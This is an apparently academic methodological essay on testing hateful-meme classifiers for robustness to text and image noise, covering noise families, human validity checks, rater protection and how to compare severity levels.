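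All five spelling groups contain only hateful sentences, so a classifier that flagged every post would score 100% on them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, with new spelling groups for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gave ChatGPT such tests in eleven languages. In the nine languages with a test of swapped letters, ChatGPT classified at least 97.1% of those sentences correctly. But on harmless sentences that quote hate to condemn it, its accuracy ranged from 1.4% to 41.0%. Some of its apparent skill with misspellings may therefore have come from flagging anything that resembled hate. A meme test should add the same noise to harmless items, so that treating odd spelling as a sign of hate doesn't raise a classifier's score.

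The Arabic and Mandarin groups also show that text families don't carry over automatically between languages. They include Arabic written in Latin letters and Mandarin written in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Chinese sounds. Neither has an English equivalent, so a tester who translates an English noise generator word for word would miss both.

Röttger and colleagues wrote their own test sentences, while other researchers have gathered misspellings from real posts. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extracted more than 600,000 of them. Human judges rated texts with these misspellings as closer to the original meaning, and harder to tell from ordinary human writing, than texts from an established error-generating program. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) turned this work into a database and toolkit. It defines a perturbation as an altered text, whether or not it fools a classifier.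 A robustness test needs this definition because a collection of only successful edits would exaggerate the average loss in performance.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a ready-made test set from such spellings. They took public comments, replaced one word in each with a spelling found on social media, and asked crowd workers whether the result was a good match for the original. The workers approved 1,339 of 1,707 sentences. The set has five types of change: repeated letters, dropped letters, special characters, mixed upper and lower case, and mixed case that spells out a second word inside the first.

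These sentences are more realistic than random typing errors, but they aren't a sample of what people post. Ye and colleagues deliberately oversampled rare types. They used spellings written by people, but chose which word to alter with their own classifier, based on its estimate of how much each word mattered to the toxicity score. The set therefore belongs with tests of deliberate disguise and is a poor estimate of everyday noise.

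Ye and colleagues also measured how well four spelling correctors recovered the original words. All four undid at least 87% of the changes in the two mixed-case types. For the other three types, the rate ranged from 29% to 81%, and no corrector was best at all three. If a platform corrects spelling before classification, the tester should leave that step on, because otherwise the grid will measure damage that the complete system would have repaired.

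### Image families

| Family | How a meme acquires it | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Somebody saves it as a JPEG, often again at each repost | JPEG quality, number of saves |
| Resampling | A website shrinks it, or a user enlarges a small copy | Scale factor |
| Blur | Somebody photographs a screen out of focus or with an unsteady hand | Radius or length of the blur |
| Sensor noise | Somebody photographs a screen in dim light | Spread of the random pixel values |
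| Colour change | A user applies a filter | Brightness, contrast or saturation factor |
| Cropping | A user trims a screenshot | Share of the picture removed |
| Borders and watermarks | A page adds a frame or its own name | Border width or letter height, relative to the picture |
| Occlusion | A sticker or emoji covers part of the picture | Share of the area covered |

Screenshots combine several of these mechanisms. *AugLy* has a function that makes a picture look like a screenshot from a social-media interface. This shrinks the meme, surrounds it with a border and adds interface text. With OCR input, that text may end up in the caption, and a watermark can have the same effect, so the tester should save the extracted text for such pictures.

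The order in which the tester adds the blur and the caption also matters. An author usually adds the caption after taking the photograph, so poor focus in the original photograph blurs the scene but leaves the letters sharp. Blurring the finished meme simulates a photograph of a screen or a print. If a dataset stores its backgrounds separately from its captions, the tester can simulate both kinds of blur.

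### Which ImageNet-C corruptions suit memes

The best-known collection of image noise is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying fifteen kinds of corruption, each at several strengths, to pictures from the ImageNet object-recognition dataset. They wanted to cover damage that occurs in natural images, but memes are composed on a screen, so only some of the fifteen suit them. The last column is a judgement based on the steps listed above.

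| Corruption | What it simulates | Suits memes? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Grain in low light | Photographs of a screen |
| Shot noise | Random variation in the amount of light | Photographs of a screen |
| Impulse noise | Stray coloured pixels from bit errors | Hardly |
| Defocus blur | A camera out of focus | Photographs of a screen |
| Frosted-glass blur | A view through frosted glass | Hardly |
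| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Photographs of a screen |
| Zoom blur | A camera moving rapidly towards its subject | Hardly |
| Snow | Falling snow | Hardly |
| Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Hardly |
| Fog | Fog over the scene | Hardly |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | Yes, as a filter |
| Contrast | Changing light and colours | Yes, as a filter |
| Elastic transformation | Small regions stretched or squeezed | Hardly |
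| Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution picture | Yes |
| JPEG compression | Traces of lossy compression | Yes |

Of the fifteen kinds of image noise, four suit memes in general, four suit photographs of a screen, and seven hardly suit memes. Real fog can hide part of the scene in a photograph but not a caption added afterwards, while simulated fog covers both. Impulse noise is more debatable. The closely related salt-and-pepper noise appeared in four of the nine conditions in HateProof, but internet file transfers check for bit errors, so few memes are likely to pick up impulse noise in transfer.

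ImageNet-C also lacks several changes that do happen to memes, including cropping, borders, watermarks and stickers. A tester who adopts the whole collection therefore includes seven doubtful corruptions and misses at least four useful ones. Tong and colleagues grouped all fifteen corruptions together and reported a single score for each model, so nobody can tell whether MemeCLIP's 2.0-point loss came from fog or from compression, which affects many real memes.

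*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers most of these gaps. Its 49 image changes include resampling, occlusion, borders, watermarks and text laid over the picture. It tests multimodal language models on general multiple-choice questions about images, not on hateful memes. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for two groups of three models each under four changes that suit memes, each at its strongest level.

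| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shrinking | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Enlarging | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Compression and resizing need separate places in the grid because resizing did these models far more harm than JPEG compression. A tester who used only JPEG compression to represent platform processing would have concluded that such processing was almost harmless. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation, which calculates new pixels from their neighbours, disturbs the small patches into which these models divide a picture. The largest losses came from enlarging pictures sixfold, which few websites would do, but enlarging them to 1.5 times their original size still caused losses of 2.3 and 3.8 points.

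Some of the changes in a general collection make a meme unreadable. Mirroring a picture from left to right lowered the scores of the nine main models by an average of 6.9 points in the same tests. On a meme, it would also reverse the caption, so it is unsuitable as ordinary noise unless the tester mirrors only the background.

AugMix, the third image family that Tong and colleagues used, chains simple edits at random and blends the results. Each picture receives a different mixture, so the noise doesn't correspond to any one mechanism. Its inventors proposed applying it to training pictures to make models more robust. As test noise, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for MemeCLIP, which is one of the 1,003 test memes, and by 1.7 points for MemeBLIP2. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.0 points.

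AugMix can show whether a classifier handles unfamiliar mixtures of edits, but not which edit lowered its performance. A classifier trained with AugMix would also have an advantage. AugMix is therefore better as an extra test condition than as a substitute for compression or resampling.

### Optimised families

Unlike the families described so far, which don't depend on the classifier under test, optimised families come from a search for changes that increase a particular model's errors. A universal image perturbation is one faint pattern, calculated in advance, that the tester adds to every picture. Gradient-chosen character edits use the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if its input changed slightly. A trigger phrase is a short, fixed string of words or characters that pushes a classifier towards one label regardless of the rest of the text.

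Such noise is meant to measure worst-case loss, but the result depends on which model was used to optimise it. Outsiders can't calculate gradients for GPT-4.1, so Tong and colleagues must have used another model to choose their character edits. The edits lowered accuracy from 0.743 to 0.708 for MemeCLIP and from 0.768 to 0.724 for MemeBLIP2, but GPT-4.1 rose from 0.738 to 0.748. Because nobody had optimised the edits against GPT-4.1, its result doesn't show that it resists optimised edits. MemeBLIP2 lost the most accuracy, but no more than it lost to ordinary typing errors, so the edits probably fall well short of its worst case.

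Altered text can also lose its effect when a company updates its model. Ye and colleagues took four altered sentences from earlier papers on attacks against Perspective. The alterations had originally lowered the toxicity scores from between 0.79 and 0.92 to between 0.07 and 0.27. The same altered sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.88 when Ye and colleagues submitted them in 2022. Testing with only these old attacks would have made the newer version look robust, even though a fresh search might have found new weaknesses.

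Noise families optimised against a model belong in a separate block of the grid, with their own average. The tester should state which model and version the search used, and whether it was the system under test. If the search used another model, the result measures how well the attack transfers to the system under test. If it used the system under test, the largest loss it found is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

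## Whether the perturbed meme is still hateful and still plausible

A changed meme belongs in a robustness test if it is both valid and realistic. It is valid if the change leaves the correct label the same, and realistic if a person or a system could plausibly have produced it. If the meme is invalid, the classifier may be right to change its decision, and the test then counts a correct answer as an error. If the meme is valid but unrealistic, the error is real but is weak evidence of how the classifier handles the posts a platform receives.

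In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) draw a similar distinction. They call an altered text valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if people believe a human wrote it. The definition of realism has to be a little broader for memes, because software alters them too. A caption with two words missing looks unnatural, but OCR software often produces such captions.

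A change can meet one condition and fail the other. In the table, a photograph of a skunk with the text "love the way you smell today" over it stands in for a hateful meme.

| Change | Does the label survive? | Is the result plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| "smell" becomes "smlel" | Yes | Yes, as a typing slip |
| Simulated snow covers the finished meme | Yes, if the words stay legible | No |
| A user crops out the skunk | No, a compliment is left | Yes |
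| Random characters replace "smell" | No | No |

### How small an edit can reverse the label

The Hateful Memes dataset contains thousands of edits made to reverse the label. After annotators had rated a meme as hateful, Kiela and colleagues had them look for "benign confounders", minimal replacements for the picture or text that would make the meme harmless. The skunk meme becomes harmless if the picture is replaced with one of roses, or the text with "skunks have a very particular smell".

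Another of their illustrations needs an even smaller edit. The words "look how many people love you" are mean over a picture of a tumbleweed. Changing just one of the six words, "love" to "hate", makes the meme harmless, because it no longer mocks anybody for being alone. Typing errors in three of the words would change more words but leave the meme just as mean. A limit on edit size therefore can't guarantee validity.

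*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that most of the hateful memes in the dataset become harmless when the caption is changed to just describe the picture.

Confounders also expose a weakness of robustness tests. A classifier that ignores pictures loses nothing under image noise, so it looks perfectly robust. But if two memes have the same caption and different pictures, and only one is hateful, that classifier must get one of them wrong. A tester who uses Hateful Memes can report how often a system gets both members of such a pair right, next to its losses under noise. The pairs are plentiful, since Lippe and colleagues count 3,200 benign confounders among the 8,500 training memes. They found that their models did well on pairs with the same picture and different texts, and poorly on pairs with the same text and different pictures. (They call the pairs with the same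 text "text confounders", whereas Kiela and colleagues use that name for memes with a replaced text, so anyone who combines figures from the two papers should check which pairs are meant.)

### Losing the target or the insult

Ordinary noise can reverse a meme's correct label. Hate speech needs both an attack and a target group, and noise may remove either. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a set of 5,000 Arabic memes, annotators mark a meme as not hateful if it is rude or insulting but doesn't target a protected category. Under such a rule, cropping out the group's name changes the correct label from hateful to not hateful, even though the insult is still there.

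Losing a word can also stop a meme from being hateful. If "smell" drops out of the skunk caption, the remaining "love the way you today" is only puzzling. The effect of paraphrasing is harder to predict. Translating the caption into a language with separate verbs for giving off a smell and for sniffing, then back into English, could produce "love the way you sniff today", which is fluent but no longer an insult. Cropping can also make a harmless post hateful. If somebody posts a screenshot of a hateful comment with a reply condemning it, and another user crops out the reply, only the hateful comment remains.

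The risk that a perturbation removes the hate depends on where the hate is. Van and Wu sorted 490 hateful memes and found 141 in which the hate came from the combination of picture and text. Replacing either one can make such a meme harmless. In the other 349, the picture or the text was hateful by itself, so damaging the other would probably not change the label. The text is usually the hateful part. Raters for *Labels or Input?* (2025) examined 200 hateful memes and attributed the hate to the caption rather than the background picture in every case.

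Validity depends on what a user of the platform would see, so before asking whether the label survives a perturbation, the tester has to decide whether it simulates a change to the post or a fault inside the system. A crop that removes a word changes the post, and the label may no longer apply. When OCR software misses a word, users still see it in the picture. The post is still hateful, and a classifier that leaves it up has made an error, even if its text input gave it little chance of detecting the hate. Tests that simulate OCR errors therefore don't need to protect the label by exempting group names, insults and negations from deletion. Exempting them would also make the test too easy, because real OCR software loses important words as well.

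### The example captions in *Rainbow Noise*

Tong and colleagues print a clean 28-word caption supporting trans rights next to four perturbed versions of it, one from each of their text families.

The typing errors alter 14 of the caption's 28 words, but a reader can still understand all of them, so the caption is still valid. It is less clearly realistic, because the noise generator garbled 14 of the 15 words with four or more letters and misspelt "rights" in three different ways. Few people type that badly, so a drop in classifier performance under this condition probably overstates the effect of ordinary typing errors.

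The gradient-chosen edits leave 16 words intact, two more than the typing errors do, but they damage the meaning much more. They remove all three occurrences of the word "trans". Strings of random letters and digits replace "human" and "freedom", and stray place names and symbols appear at the start. Much of the sentence is gibberish, and a reader could not tell from the words which group it is about.

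This caption is supportive and stays harmless without the group's name, but the same edits to a hateful caption could remove its target. "Harmless" might then be the correct label for the garbled meme, and a classifier that changed its decision would be right. MemeCLIP's 3.5-point accuracy loss under these edits is a net loss of about 35 test memes. The loss would be the same if the edits had reversed the correct label of 35 memes and the classifier had changed its decision to match each time.

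Tong and colleagues altered only the transcripts, so a person looking at the picture would presumably still see the original words and give the original label. The changed decisions would then be errors, but they would result from a mismatch between text and picture that no ordinary user or OCR program would produce. Tong and colleagues describe all four text families as realistic but report no human check of the captions.

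Their trigger phrases are a clearer example of a valid but unrealistic change. Each one is a few nonsense syllables placed before the complete caption. The caption keeps its meaning, but nobody would write it this way except to fool a classifier.

### How people judge altered texts and pictures

Researchers who have asked people to judge altered texts have found many of them invalid. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine published word-replacement attack methods against classifiers that sort film and service reviews into positive and negative. They showed 378 adults the altered reviews that had fooled the classifiers, mixed with unaltered reviews. The table gives the results for all nine methods together and for three of them separately.

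| Texts | People gave the correct label | People thought a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Altered by FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Altered by Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Texts produced by the Kuleshov method almost always kept their label but looked artificial. BAE's texts looked more natural than most, but people labelled them hardly more accurately than if they had guessed. A tester who checks only the label or only naturalness would therefore keep one of these methods by mistake.

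Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed the class readers assigned to 28% of the texts. That overstates the damage, because readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. The alterations account for the difference, about 17 percentage points. Tests of realism also need a baseline, because readers thought a computer had altered a fifth of the genuine reviews.

Automatic checks were a poor substitute for readers. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw both the original and altered versions reported new errors in 40.6%. The number of replaced words didn't predict validity either, although texts with more replacements looked more suspicious. These results are for English reviews of at most 50 words. Misspellings may well preserve validity better than replaced words, since readers can often correct them easily.

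In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage to a picture people tolerate. About 2,000 participants decided whether photographs showed a car. The experiment used eight kinds of change, including blur, JPEG compression and altered contrast. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. For each kind of change, the researchers sorted the pictures by how visibly they had changed and used a statistical test to find the point at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. They argue that a classifier should stay reliable up to that point but need not beyond it.

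The limits depend on the pictures. On a scale of visible change from 0 to 1, people tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ordinary photographs but only up to 0.60 on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. A limit for recognising cars therefore can't be applied to memes, where people also have to read small letters. To make the comparison with a machine fairer, Hu and colleagues also showed each picture for only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to take in a captioned meme.

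Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, testing 7,718 people on fourteen kinds of image damage. Some kinds, such as different types of random noise, affected people similarly but affected classifiers differently, so one human check might cover several similar kinds of damage. The experiment covered only changes to pixel values, so crops still need a separate check.

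### A human check on 200 memes

A check for one perturbation at one severity can borrow most of its design from these experiments.

1. The tester draws 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes at random, without looking at the classifier's decisions.
2. The tester makes a clean and a perturbed version of each, as a user would see them. If the noise changes the words, this means redrawing the caption in both versions.
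3. Two groups of raters each see half of the memes clean and the other half perturbed, in random order. The groups get opposite halves, so nobody sees both versions of a meme. Three people judge each version.
4. Each rater decides whether the meme is hateful under a written definition, names the group it attacks and states how sure they are.
5. Only then does the rater judge whether the meme looks like something that a person or a website could have produced.

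The versions should be kept apart because someone who has read the sharp caption can fill in the blurred one from memory. Raters also shouldn't know which memes were altered or which answer the tester hopes for. The question about the group under attack identifies memes that are still unpleasant but have lost their target.

Asking raters how confident they are helps to separate damaged memes from ambiguous ones. In a manual check for *FBHM* (2026), another set of test memes, high-confidence judgements matched the labels 98.4% of the time and medium-confidence ones only 10.0%. Few of the judgements must have been less confident, since overall agreement was close to perfect.

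Raters' answers are less decisive on whether a perturbed meme is plausible than on whether it is still hateful. They can judge whether a typing error is realistic, but they have little idea what OCR software or a website's compression does. For OCR and compression noise, comparing the perturbed memes with real OCR output or real uploads gives better evidence.

Suppose a tester is checking a moderate blur. Three raters label each version of a meme, and the tester compares the majority label with the dataset's label.

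| | Perturbed version matches | Perturbed version doesn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version matches | 166 | 16 | 182 |
| Clean version doesn't match | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Raters agreed with the dataset's labels on 91% of the clean memes and 86% of the blurred ones, so the validity loss is 5 percentage points. Measuring the loss against perfect agreement would have given 14 points, most of which reflect ordinary disagreement about hate speech. Even Kiela and colleagues' trained annotators reached only 83% to 87% accuracy, depending on the batch.

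The uncertainty comes from the memes whose clean and perturbed versions give different results. Let b be the number that match only when clean (16), c the number that match only when perturbed (6) and n the total number of memes (200). The loss is (b − c)/n, or 5 points, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √21.5/200, or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.5 to 9.5 points.

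Suppose the tester decided in advance to discard any severity level if the upper end of its interval exceeds 10 points. The blur narrowly passes when both classes are pooled. But 13 of the 16 memes in the top right cell were hateful, as were 3 of the 6 in the bottom left cell. The 100 hateful memes alone show a loss of 10 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 17.6, while the harmless memes show no net loss. The blur hid insults but did not create any, so averaging over both classes halved the apparent loss. The rule should therefore apply to each class separately, which means this blur level fails.

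Using the upper end of the interval also prevents a small check from passing every level. Under a rule that discarded a level only when people did significantly worse, as in the test used by Hu and colleagues, a tester with twenty memes would rarely discard any. Such intervals can be wide. *FBHM* estimates that 54% of missed hateful memes share a certain pattern, with an interval from 40.4% to 67.0%, which corresponds to a sample of about 50.

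Even 200 memes are too few to confirm small losses in accuracy. If a classifier loses 2 points of accuracy under the blur, a validity loss of between 0.5 and 9.5 points could explain all of it. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take more than 4,000 memes at the same rate of disagreement. Raters have less work if they judge the memes on which the classifier's decision changed, mixed with a random sample of the others so that they can't guess why a meme was chosen. The random sample also reveals errors the test would otherwise miss, where the classifier keeps its decision after the correct label has changed.

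**Agreement among raters.** A majority label means little if the raters are guessing. Kappa corrects their agreement for chance with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If raters agree on 90% of clean judgements and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.80. If agreement falls to 80% on the blurred memes, kappa falls to 0.60, which suggests that the blur has made the memes ambiguous even where the majority label hasn't changed. Kiela and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 for their clean memes and *AHA-Memes* reports 0.91 for its hateful label, so kappa for blurred memes has to be compared with kappa for clean memes from the same dataset.

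The tester should calculate agreement before removing difficult items. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) reports 93.7% agreement in an audit of 200 memes, but all of them came from a group whose labels were already highly consistent. Agreement on a random sample would probably have been lower.

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) had four annotators rate the readability of altered sentences from 1 to 5 and discarded individual sentences that scored below 3. Readability is only part of validity, since a readable sentence may have lost its target. Discarding individual items also leaves each noise condition with a different set of memes, so the tester would have to recalculate the clean baseline for each set. Dropping a whole severity level instead keeps the same memes in every remaining condition. If even the mildest level fails, the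 tester has to drop the whole noise family.

To save work, the tester can check the strongest level of an ordinary noise family first and accept the milder levels if it passes. Combinations of text and image noise need a separate check, because a reader who can recover a misspelt word from a sharp picture and a correctly spelt word from a blurred one may not be able to recover a misspelt word from a blurred picture. The tester should at least check the strongest remaining text noise combined with the strongest remaining image noise.

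### Testing on real differences between memes

Some would object that this effort goes into the wrong kind of test, because real memes differ from a classifier's training data in having new topics, jokes and drawing styles, not a measured amount of blur. A classifier that copes with simulated noise may still fail on them. The alternative is to split a collection of real memes so that the classifier trains on one kind and is tested on another.

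Liu, Geigle and colleagues (2022), in *FigMemes*, split three datasets by text and by picture. One was their own collection of 5,141 political memes from the message board 4chan, labelled for figurative language such as irony and metaphor. The others were MAMI, labelled for types of misogyny, and Memotion 2, labelled for humour, sarcasm and similar qualities. For the text split, they used a computer to group captions with similar meanings into topics, then trained classifiers on one topic and tested them on others. For the picture split, they sorted the memes by hand into photographs, drawings, infographics and mixtures, then trained classifiers on either photographs or drawings and tested them on the other types.

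On MAMI, F1 fell by up to 14.1 points when the topic changed and up to 20.1 when the visual style changed. The largest drop came when a classifier trained on photographs was tested on drawings. On the political memes, however, a new topic made little difference unless the test memes had no text, and on Memotion 2 a new visual style hardly mattered. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, simulated noise never lowered accuracy or F1 by more than about 8 points when a classifier had both the text and the picture, so the larger losses on MAMI give the objection some support.

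But nobody can tell what caused these losses. The drawings in MAMI may contain different types of misogyny from the photographs, or the same types in different proportions, and may have longer captions or subtler jokes. The classifier was also tested on different memes in each case, and one set may have been harder. With simulated noise, the memes and their labels stay the same and only one thing changes, so the tester can attribute a loss to blur and compare it with the loss from typing errors, which no split of real memes allows. *FigMemes* also varied text and pictures separately, and leaves joint shifts, which a grid covers, to future work.

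There is also evidence, though from a distant task, that performance on simulated damage predicts performance on real damage. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. It found a very strong correlation between how well models did on artificially damaged pictures and how well they did on pictures taken in real bad conditions. This supports using simulated noise to rank systems, but it doesn't show that real noise will reduce performance by the same amount. The result also may not carry over to memes, which can depend on jokes in a way that street scenes don't.

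A meme tester can run a similar comparison on a small scale by photographing 100 memes on a screen with a phone, then comparing the classifier's loss on the photographs with its loss under simulated blur and sensor noise. The memes are the same and their labels are known, so the comparison tests only how realistic the simulated noise is. For text, misspellings collected from real posts can serve as the real noise. *ContiGuard* (2026), a system for detecting toxic text, uses nine types of generated noise for its main tests and the human-written spellings in NoisyHate as an outside check. A test on an unfamiliar topic or style is still worth running alongside the grid, with its result reported separately.

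### Protecting raters and controlling the data

The human check exposes people to hateful material, and noise increases that exposure because raters have to look longer at a blurred insult to read it. In the example above, three raters judge both versions of 200 memes, which makes 1,200 judgements. Twelve raters would make 100 each, half of them on hateful memes.

Before they agree to take part, raters need to know that the material might be offensive or hateful, as *AHA-Memes* told its annotators. Dyrmishi and colleagues admitted only adults, even though their texts were just reviews. A tester can also let raters skip any item or stop without losing pay, keep sessions short, and offer someone to talk to, particularly for raters from the groups under attack. Instructions can use harmless illustrations like the skunk. Kiela and colleagues removed some of the most distressing content, such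 as self-injury and child exploitation, before the later rounds of annotation.

Liu, Geigle and colleagues applied a black-and-white filter to memes during annotation to soften gory or obscene pictures. This is sensible for labelling unperturbed memes, but in a noise check the filter is itself a perturbation. It would hide a colour change completely and might make a crop or blur harder to judge. Testers who use the filter should apply it to both the original and perturbed versions of every meme, and check colour changes without it.

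Publishing the perturbed memes is risky because a list of the altered versions a classifier missed would help people get hateful memes past a filter. Average losses per cell are enough for most readers. Researchers who want to repeat the test need the identifiers of the original memes, the code for the ordinary noise and the random seeds. With these, they can rebuild the noisy set if they have access to the originals. The tester can limit access to optimised edits and decisions on single items to people with a stated research purpose and the company whose classifier failed.

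*FigMemes* is a precedent for restricted access. Its creators ask users for an academic affiliation and don't allow search engines to index the data. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, announced the release of all their code and perturbation scripts, along with 10,000 augmented samples, and state no conditions of access. The samples carry a modest risk because they use back-translation and AugMix, which don't target a particular classifier. Scripts that search for damaging edits are more sensitive, and a tester can restrict them while releasing the rest.

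## Making severity levels comparable

Whether text noise or image noise lowers a classifier's score more depends partly on how strong the tester makes each one. Settings such as "level 3 blur" and "15% of characters changed" share no unit. If the character noise lowers the score more, the classifier may be worse at handling noisy text, or the character noise may have been stronger. Typing errors garbled half the words in the example caption from Tong and colleagues. If they had garbled one word in twenty, they might have done less damage than the image noise, and text would have looked more robust than images.

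### Visible strength and actual damage

Severity levels aren't comparable even between two changes to the same picture, as Saxena and colleagues showed in March 2026 with VLM-RobustBench. Of its 49 image changes, 42 come in low, mid and high versions and seven are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The researchers tested 11 open models from four families on 869 MMBench questions, most of which need the picture, and 532 professional-level questions from MMMU-Pro. They altered only the pictures. The main averages cover the nine models that answer directly and exclude the two that reason before answering.

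On MMBench, low glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness, the high level, lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging the picture sixfold lowered accuracy the most, by up to 33.9 points for one model and by 29.5 and 30.8 points for the two models that reason before answering. Turning the picture upside down, which has no severity levels, lowered accuracy by 10.3 points.

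The 1.6-point average loss may be too low, since the paper also gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models. If both figures were right, the other six models would have lost only 0.4 points on average. But even a 4.0-point loss is half the loss from mild glass blur.

The next table shows the average loss on MMBench for two model families.

| Change | Qwen3-VL: low, mid, high | InternVL3.5: low, mid, high |
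|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |

Visible strength predicts damage poorly because people and models rely on different things in a picture. Darkening looks drastic, but it changes all pixels in proportion, so edges and shapes stay where they were. Low-level glass blur looks slight, but it shuffles pixels within the small patches that these models process. Saxena and colleagues think this harms the models in much the same way as resizing. They don't explain why glass blur does less harm at higher levels. The extra smoothing at those levels may hide the jagged edges left by the shuffled pixels.

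Glass blur doesn't harm every model this much. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) found that glass blur and brightness changes were the least harmful image perturbations across five tasks. A tester therefore can't assume that a perturbation is as difficult for one model as it was for another. Setting the levels so that a reference model's score drops equally in both channels doesn't help either, because that model would then appear equally robust in both by construction, and the levels wouldn't suit any other model. High shot noise, for example, lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen3-VL models' by 5.1.

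Saxena and colleagues also counted how often a stronger level did less damage than the level below it. This happened at least once in 30.2% of the combinations of model and change on MMBench, and in 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the count includes reversals of any size, and one question on MMBench is worth only 0.12 points. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals are real because fixed random seeds make every noisy picture reproducible. But they made only one noisy version of each picture at each level, and another seed might have put the levels in a different order. The reversal for glass blur is more convincing because it appears in both families in the table and in the averages on both benchmarks.

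### The self-captioning study

Published comparisons of text and image noise usually pair severity levels by number. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, graded most of their text and image noise from 1 to 5. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, a fully retrained model kept 84.9% of its clean score under the strongest image noise and 73.7% under the strongest text noise. They conclude that such models are more sensitive to text noise, but level 5 text noise isn't necessarily as severe as level 5 image noise. They also found that models kept more than half of their score on three question-answering datasets when every picture was blank. Many of the questions can evidently be answered without the picture, which limits how much any image noise can lower the score.

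Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) built on the same noise code in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*. Their method adds machine-written descriptions of the pictures to a model's training text, so the text repeats part of what the picture shows. This is meant to teach the model to use either the text or the image when the other is damaged. They trained each of five models three times, with descriptions on 0%, 25% and 50% of the training items, which gives 15 set-ups.

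The study's comparison of text noise with image noise uses GQA, another set of questions about photographs, rather than Hateful Memes, which is also one of its datasets. The table shows each change in score as a percentage of the clean score, for the five models trained without added descriptions.

| Model | Clean score | Image noise, level 1 | Image noise, level 5 | Text noise, level 1 | Text noise, level 5 |
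|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | 29.8 | −2.9% | −10.0% | −28.6% | −69.3% |
| SmolVLM 500M | 31.7 | −1.6% | −11.0% | −19.7% | −57.1% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 39.7 | −0.7% | −9.7% | −15.1% | −54.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | 33.3 | +0.1% | −0.7% | −25.0% | −74.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 37.2 | −0.9% | −5.5% | −23.2% | −77.9% |

In all 15 set-ups, the mildest text noise was more harmful than the strongest image noise. The text noise lowered scores by 15.1% to 34.8%, while the effect of the image noise ranged from an 11.2% loss to a 9.2% gain.

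One reason is that text noise is substantial even at the lowest level. Ryan and colleagues give the example of a 33-character question, "The elephant is in front of what?" At level 1, deletion removes two characters, insertion adds three and replacement changes five. Level 1 noise therefore amounts to between 6% and 15% of the question's length, depending on the method. At level 5, replacement makes the question unreadable.

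Noise in a question can hide what the model is supposed to do, whereas a meme classifier's task is always the same and text noise affects only the caption. These results are therefore weak evidence that meme classifiers are more sensitive to noise in the text than in the image.

Relative changes can also mislead. The 9.2% gain came from the LLaVA-OneVision 4B model trained with descriptions on 25% of the items, which rose from a clean score of only 28.6 to about 31.2 under noise. The version without descriptions lost 0.7% under the same noise but still scored higher, at about 33.1.

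For Hateful Memes, Ryan and colleagues report results only under impulse noise on images, so there is no text result to compare them with. Versions of SmolVLM trained with more descriptions tended to be more stable, except the version with descriptions on every item, whose relative change of about −4.07 they call catastrophic. That figure is either a percentage, which would make the loss smaller than every text loss in the table, or a fraction, which would make it a loss of about 407% and is possible only if the metric can be negative.

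### Four ways to match strength

The simplest rule is to use equal parameters, such as 10% of the letters and 10% of the pixels. Such a test is easy to repeat, but the same number can have very different effects. Changing 10% of the letters damages far more than 10% of the words, while changing 10% of the pixels may leave every shape in the picture recognisable. Shen and colleagues point out that the same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. The effect of a setting measured in pixels also depends on the size of the picture. The strongest watermark in VLM-RobustBench has a letter size of 72 pixels, which is 24% of the height of a 300-pixel picture but only 6% of the height of a 1,200-pixel one.

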